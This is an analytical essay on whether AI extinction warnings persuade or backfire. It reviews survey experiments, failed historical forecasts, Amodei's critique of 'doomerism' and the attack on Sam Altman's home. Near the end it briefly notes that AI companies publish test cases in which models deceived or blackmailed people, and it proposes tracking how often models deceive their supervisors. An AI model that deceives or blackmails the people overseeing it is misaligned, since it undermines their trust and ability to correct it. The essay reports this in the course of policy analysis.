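The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the result most favourable to the complaint. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

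This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes individuals stop caring about bias or job losses. But people can rate every risk as worrying, while parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions. Hoes and Gilardi's article also concentrates on beliefs, although the team had asked participants about policies and invited them to sign a petition.

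The claim about institutions needs its own evidence. One version holds that extinction talk creates hype and investment, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. The success of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment need not stop anyone from dealing with present harms. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and bills before and after prominent warnings.

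### Why existential risk came last in a ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues report the most discouraging result for AI extinction warnings. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages they had written, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

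The team used a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set for motivating action, such as signing a petition. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero. Respondents can't call every message compelling, so the method is good at separating messages that would all score high on an ordinary rating scale.

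The survey's ranking cannot show whether any message works. One of the 18 messages must come first and another last, whether all of them would persuade people to sign a petition or none would. The survey had no comparison group that read no messages, and participants did not have to take any action. In the team's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the worry to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So jobs, the winning theme, may not produce much political action.

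Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One line, about a chatbot therapist that made the speaker doubt reality, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Another author might have written better messages about extinction. The four authors work for an AI risk campaign group (the Seismic Foundation), a campaign agency (Blue State) and a think tank (the Centre for Future Generations). They argue for leading with everyday harms and using the resulting pressure to win safety tests and audits that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This does not invalidate the ranking, but the people who chose the messages also had a strategy to recommend.

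The paper explains the result partly by saying that reminders of death make people defensive, but acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The ranking also fits a simpler explanation, that people find a threat to their job easier to picture.

### Readers and listeners before and after a warning

Two studies from 2026 asked people similar questions before and after a long warning. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys.

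Among the 89 respondents, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by about six points, and 54 people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

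The event didn't put most listeners off, but they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93 percent already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement before Soares spoke. There was no comparison group, listeners answered the second survey at the event, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey didn't cover whether they thought anything could be done or what they did later.

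In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms, and analysed the answers of 97 readers.

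The readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and became less confident that safety testing can prevent harm. The evidence for both changes was strong. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, was about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the changes. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about whether humans might lose control of AI, the central claim of many extinction warnings.

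In Witte's terms, the fall in confidence about testing looks like a loss of efficacy, though Hou and colleagues do not describe it that way. It could hurt a campaign for mandatory safety tests if readers decide that tests are useless, but it may help a campaign for a ban. The finding is less secure than the one about AI's effect on society, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The team tested whether the Doomsday group's change differed from zero, but did not compare it with the change among people who read neutral texts, and asked the final questions in the same session as the reading.

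### The experiment that AI campaigners need

A better test would randomly assign people to read an AI extinction warning, the same warning with a specific demand, a warning about job losses with an equally specific demand, or an unrelated text. The first two texts could use the sentence in Christiano's lectures about a takeover within three years, with and without his call to stop training larger models. All the texts should take equally long to read, so that fatigue isn't mistaken for despair. The experimenter should measure participants' sense of efficacy as well as their fear, give them a real chance to donate or write to a representative, and repeat the measurements some weeks later.

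The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the demand raises policy support by 2.5 points out of 100, about as much as the best climate intervention did, and answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The experiment would then need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

| Study | Outcome measured | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
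| Feinberg and Willer (climate) | Belief, willingness to cut emissions | More scepticism after dire messages among believers in a just world | A reliable effect, with samples of 97 and 45 |
| O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (climate) | Attention, feelings about images | Fear held attention but left people feeling helpless | What people went on to do |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues (climate) | Belief, policy support, sharing, tree planting | Doom raised sharing by 12.1 percent but reduced planting | Whether despair or lack of time reduced planting |
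| O’Boyle and colleagues (climate) | Perceived manipulation, intentions, engagement with headlines | Doom seemed more manipulative, and suspicious readers intended to do less | That doom headlines caused the lower intentions |
| Hoes and Gilardi (AI) | Beliefs about existential and present harms | More concern about extinction, no consistent fall in concern about present harms | Effects on laws, funding or news coverage |
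| Trippenbach and colleagues (AI) | Relative appeal of 18 messages | Existential risk last of six themes | Whether any message leads to action |
| Kestin and Soares (AI) | Risk estimate, confidence, priority | Average risk estimate up by six points | Effects on a general audience, or lasting effects |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday group (AI) | Beliefs about AI's effects, control and safety testing | Less favourable view of AI, less trust in testing | Change relative to a control group, or any action |

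## How to judge the risk of backlash

Backlash is an effect of a warning that harms the warning's own cause. An experiment can record how people feel an hour after reading a warning, but backlash may take decades to appear or be too rare for an experiment to detect. Forecasters lose credibility only after the dates they predicted pass, and a sample of a thousand people is unlikely to include anyone who would attack an executive. Hoes and Gilardi could test whether warnings distract people from present harms, and found little distraction. The evidence on lost credibility and violence comes mostly from history, court reports and surveys.

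### What Ehrlich's failures cost

Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any crash programmes. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia did kill people that decade, but the toll was in the low millions, and world food production grew faster than population.

In 1980 Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose an imaginary $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket's inflation-adjusted price fell by $576.07,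 and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for that amount in October 1990.

Ehrlich's bet on metal prices is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Metal prices are a poor measure of hunger, and economists who later reran the bet over other ten-year periods found that Ehrlich would have won in most of them. But he had accepted the terms and expected to win, so critics could fairly hold the result against him.

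Critics now cite failures like these as an argument against AI extinction warnings. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS treats alarm about AI as the latest in a long line of panics and argues that all the earlier ones were mistaken. He begins with forecasts of famine, noting that writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, half of today's population. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, Ben Landau-Taylor gives a similar list, which runs from the fear of bombers between the wars through nuclear winter, overpopulation and pollution to AI.

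Landau-Taylor is the more careful of the two, and says we should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. He also describes how a cause loses its audience. Researchers attach caveats to a frightening scenario, popularisers drop them, and the public remembers the date. After twenty or thirty years, people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. One of his examples is *AI 2027*, an influential scenario published in 2025. It needed an added note explaining that 2027 was only its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. People who remember only the title may count it as a failure once 2027 ends.

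### What a failed prophecy proves about the next one

Lewis accepts that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, which is an exception to his rule because it means people have used doom language about at least one real danger. He also calls a 2019 forecast a failure for predicting that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. A pandemic began within about a year and, by his figure, killed 7 million in three years.

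Doom language by itself can be weak evidence of whether a threat is real, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alleged threats to civilisation are real, and that people use doom language about 80 percent of the real threats and 90 percent of the false ones. They will then use it about 80 real threats and 810 false ones. Someone who knows only that a threat has been described this way should put the chance that it is real at 80 in 890, or about 9 percent, compared with 10 percent before hearing the description.

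The estimate would drop a lot only if people described most real threats calmly. If people used doom language for only 20 percent of the real threats, the estimate would fall to 20 in 830, or about 2.4 percent. Neither Lewis nor Landau-Taylor shows that this happens.

The record of failures may still be a good reason to start from a low figure such as 10 percent. But a critic who takes that figure from a list of failed prophecies, then lowers it because AI warnings sound like prophecies, counts the same evidence twice. The list is also biased on extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a forecast of extinction that came true.

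Ehrlich's failure would matter more if AI researchers had made the same mistake. He extrapolated population growth and underestimated how fast farming would improve. People who expect dangerous AI soon usually extrapolate technical progress. They may be wrong for a different reason, perhaps because they assume that progress will continue or that greater ability brings a desire for power.

### When a warning works

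A warning that people act on can look false afterwards. Landau-Taylor lists smog, acid rain and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer among the problems that industrial society has mostly solved. He credits industry's ability to clean up after itself, but he also says that most wealthy countries made companies adopt the improvements. So the warnings about these problems may have succeeded.

*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) gives an older example. In September 1924, Winston Churchill published an essay arguing that new weapons might allow mankind to exterminate itself, and he expected poison gas to do worse harm in the future. Less than a year later, governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare, and armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War. Harper doesn't show that Churchill's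 essay contributed to the treaty, and the gas attacks of the First World War are a more likely cause.

Anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that people heeded the warning, but the claim is more believable from someone who said beforehand what would prevent the disaster. Ehrlich had said that no crash programme would prevent the famines, and high-yielding wheat and rice were already spreading in Asia when his book appeared. Paul Christiano's three-year forecast assumed that AI development would continue at full speed, so if governments slow it down and no takeover happens, he will have a defence that Ehrlich lacked. That defence will do little to persuade people who heard only the three-year figure.

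O'Leary's caution means that the prophetic form of a warning is no reason to believe or dismiss the threat. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024) similarly argues that people's fascination with the end of the world has little to do with why climate scientists expect catastrophes. It leaves open whether the experts who predict AI doom are responding to good evidence.

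### Amodei's case against "doomerism"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that AI warnings have already caused a backlash. He makes the case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and more broadly a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. In his account, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. They borrowed the language of religion and science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says the subject then became polarised, and by 2025 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities, although the danger was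 closer. He advises people to admit uncertainty and to ask for limited rules until stronger evidence appears.

Amodei hopes to "jolt people awake", and he imagines a security official calling powerful AI possibly the most serious threat to national security ever. He also says the odds are good if people act decisively. In O'Leary's terms, he writes in the comic frame and objects to the tragic one.

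He says himself that his explanation of the backlash is an impression. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects it in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He blames a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. He also blames the passage of time, because when nobody had died yet, people took that as proof that the warnings were overblown. He considers "quasi-religious" an insult used in place of an answer, though he concedes that campaigners made mistakes, including the open letter that called for a pause. If Mowshowitz is right, gentler wording would have helped the campaigners very little.

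Neither man offers data that would settle this. Researchers could check whether voters turned against regulation after hearing dire warnings, or whether politicians changed their minds while voters did not. Some facts in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) favour Mowshowitz. Some of the largest technology companies spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying over nine months. By June 2026 the Trump administration had begun to turn towards regulation, and the House of Representatives had a bipartisan bill, so the gridlock Amodei described was perhaps already easing.

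Amodei's claim that fatalism is self-fulfilling has some indirect support. In April 2024 Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, asked 2,053 Americans how bleak they thought the country's future was and whether it could overcome its problems. Among the most pessimistic third, average motivation to vote was about 10 percent lower. Pessimists also took part less in activities such as attending rallies and donating to campaigns. But the questions were not about AI, and people may become pessimistic about the country because they have already given up on politics.

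### Whether doom language leads to violence

On 10 April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old Texan over an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The authorities allege that he set an outside gate on fire with a Molotov cocktail, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, as Rodriguez reported in Newsday. Nobody was injured in the attack. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May and also faces federal charges.

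Prosecutors say the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home had written against AI companies and was carrying a list of executives' names and addresses. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

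In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, treats the case as part of a trend. She argues that people who think the end is near will tolerate more risk and accept more extreme remedies. Before the attack, the accused man had told a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity, and the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end times to justify brutality. She wants AI leaders to be open about risks but to stop using apocalyptic language.

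Abrams chose cases in which someone became violent, so they cannot show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans, or about 100 million adults, thought they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anyone. If the lawyer is right about the psychosis, it is hard to know whether milder language would have made a difference in this case.

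Two weeks earlier Abrams had recommended a different remedy, which was stronger democracy. She began with an attack four days before the one on Altman's home, when someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre. The note left on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS" and did not mention extinction, so people can evidently attack the AI industry's supporters without believing the world is ending. Abrams argued that governments should respond to public grievances about AI and loosen their ties with technology companies, and that police should look for signs of violent intent and leave peaceful opponents alone. Police had already begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible security threat. Violence can therefore also harm a cause by bringing peaceful campaigners under suspicion.

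The democratic remedy seems sound for people with a grievance that a council or parliament could settle. It is harder to apply to someone who expects extinction within three years, because democracy is slow, as Abrams notes. So people who warn of such short deadlines have a particular reason to name lawful actions that people can take in time.

### Which beliefs go with extreme measures

Matthew Billet and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans from six religious and nonreligious groups for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They asked how soon the world would end, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each respondent then considered one of five kinds of global risk, so only about 280 answered questions about technological risks, which included AI.

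People who thought the end was near and humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action, according to the UC Irvine press release *Apocalypse now?*. Those who expected a divine power to end the world were less supportive of such action. AI extinction warnings encourage both beliefs associated with support for extreme action. This seems at first to support Abrams.

But the survey did not ask about attacking anyone. Felton reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (2026) that the extreme actions were spending 10 percent of America's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. A campaigner for AI safety might welcome the spending but be horrified by a coup. The phrase "end of the world" was also broad. Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction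 and others mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation.

The data are also correlational, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Believing that the end is near may make people favour drastic measures, or people who already want to overthrow the government may find the end of the world easier to believe in. But the links remained when the team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking.

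The researchers were puzzled to find that people who thought the end would be good were also more supportive of extreme action. In *Apocalypse Then, Now—and Future?* (2020), Bron Taylor, a scholar of religion who began studying radical environmentalists in the late 1980s, describes activists who fit that pattern. They used civil disobedience and sabotage, and many believed that civilisation was heading for ecological collapse. Some thought that the sooner it came the better, because the survivors might learn to live within nature's limits. Others in the same subculture made similar forecasts but proposed only that people stop having children, under the slogan "live long and die out".

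Taylor does not discuss AI or assess how often these activists harmed people, but his case suggests that AI warnings carry a different risk. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to hasten the disaster, because no one would survive to enjoy a better world. Violence is more likely to come from someone who thinks it would prevent the disaster.

### Where AI differs from the environment

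Carson was an outsider to the pesticide industry, whose spokesmen attacked her literary style, but many AI warnings come from people who run AI companies. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", whereas no pesticide maker in 1962 suggested that its product might endanger humanity. Listeners may believe such a warning because it goes against the speaker's interest, or suspect that the speaker is advertising how powerful the product is. Leaders who give the warning and keep building the technology encourage that suspicion. In an Anthropic survey that Abrams cites, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

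Harper, who compares the 1920s with the present, calls extinction panics "elite panics", stirred up by powerful people who fear for their position when society changes. But people who are anxious about their privileges can still be right about a weapon. One of Harper's own examples, the biologist J.B.S. Haldane, wrote about the destructive force inside the atom twenty years before Hiroshima.

AI also differs from climate change in who can act, since a few companies and governments control the most advanced systems. Pesticides and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are closer precedents, because regulators could deal with a limited number of manufacturers. Those few companies and governments can still act on AI even if most of the public despairs. A warning that depresses ordinary readers but persuades company staff and officials could therefore do more good than harm, and losing credibility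 with those officials would be especially damaging. The same concentration makes violence easier to aim, because a warning about AI can lead readers to blame a handful of people with known addresses, whereas nearly everyone shares the blame for car exhaust. The environmental scholars did not consider these differences, which are inferences from how the AI industry is organised.

The public can also see less of the evidence about AI than it could about pesticides. Carson's readers could look for dead birds. AI companies publish cases in which their models deceived or blackmailed people during tests, but outsiders cannot inspect unreleased models.

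Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, disagree about how much this matters. One side thinks AI warnings resemble Christian prophecy more than climate science does. The warnings describe a sudden break in history, caused by a single superior mind and ending in destruction or a virtual paradise, while climate scientists describe a gradual process with measurable causes. Climate scientists also have a better record: of 17 model projections published since 1970, ten closely matched the warming that followed. AI researchers promised too much for decades. For example, Japan put $850 million into its Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1981 and ended in disappointment in 1992.

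The other side replies that environmentalism has an apocalyptic streak too, and that scholars have compared parts of it to religious sects. In both environmentalism and AI, forecasts of intermediate steps have come true, but the final catastrophe has not arrived. A sound prediction also doesn't always need a precedent. Einstein predicted gravitational waves from theory in 1916, about a century before anyone detected them directly.

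The point about intermediate forecasts is the best one in this dispute, and AI's progress has made it stronger. As Amodei observed, AI struggled with elementary arithmetic three years before his essay, and by January 2026 some of the best engineers he knew were leaving almost all their coding to it. The old record of broken promises is now a poor guide to what AI can do. But this progress does not confirm that capable systems will kill people. Before Einstein used his theory to predict gravitational waves, it had accounted numerically for an oddity in Mercury's orbit. People who expect an AI takeover could offer a similar test by publishing dated predictions of earlier signs, such as how often new models will deceive their supervisors in a particular experiment. Such a forecast could fail without discrediting the whole cause, and if it came true, people outside the companies could check it.
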